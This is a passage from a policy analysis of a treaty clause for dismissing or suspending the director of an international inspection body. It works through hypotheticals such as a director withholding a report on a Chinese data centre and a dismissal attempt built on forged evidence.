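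| Decision | Three of the five judges must find it highly probable that a ground exists; the director then loses the post without a vote |
| Suspension | Only the panel can suspend, on full pay, if it sees credible evidence and a risk of interference; the suspension ends after 150 days at the latest |

UN tribunals use "highly probable" to describe how likely the alleged facts must be under the standard between the two that clashed in Khan's case. Requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt would protect almost any captured director who avoided putting things in writing.

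Suppose a director friendly to China has held back a report on a Chinese data centre for eight months, and China has the 12 votes needed to block a dismissal that requires two-thirds of the board. Seven other members apply to the panel, which suspends the director because the director controls the files. Investigators then compare the date on the inspectors' draft with the date the board learned of it. If the treaty requires unresolved doubts to reach the board within 60 days, the director has to explain the other six months. If, like the Chemical Weapons Convention, it sets no deadline, the director can say that consultations were continuing, and the panel will probably have to accept that.

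The clause would not cover a director who merely sympathised with one side. Amano's reported assurances to the American ambassador in 2009 would not have met any of these grounds without proof of an instruction or an altered finding. Other governments learned of the assurances only through leaked cables.

Suppose the director is honest and has reported a breach by an American company. The United States and six allies apply with forged bank records that show a payment from Beijing, and the forgery is convincing enough for the panel to order a suspension. A deputy with full powers takes over, so the report on the company still goes to the board. The investigators get the bank's own records and find no payment. The director returns to work within 150 days, whereas Bustani never returned, but the United States has still kept the director away for up to five months. If it could do this every year,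 the director might spend 600 days of a four-year term suspended, so the treaty should allow a second suspension only on new evidence.

The accusers might also say that their proof comes from a source they cannot reveal. The panel would have to disregard that proof, because a director can't answer evidence without seeing it. If the source was telling the truth, a director who had taken money would keep the job.
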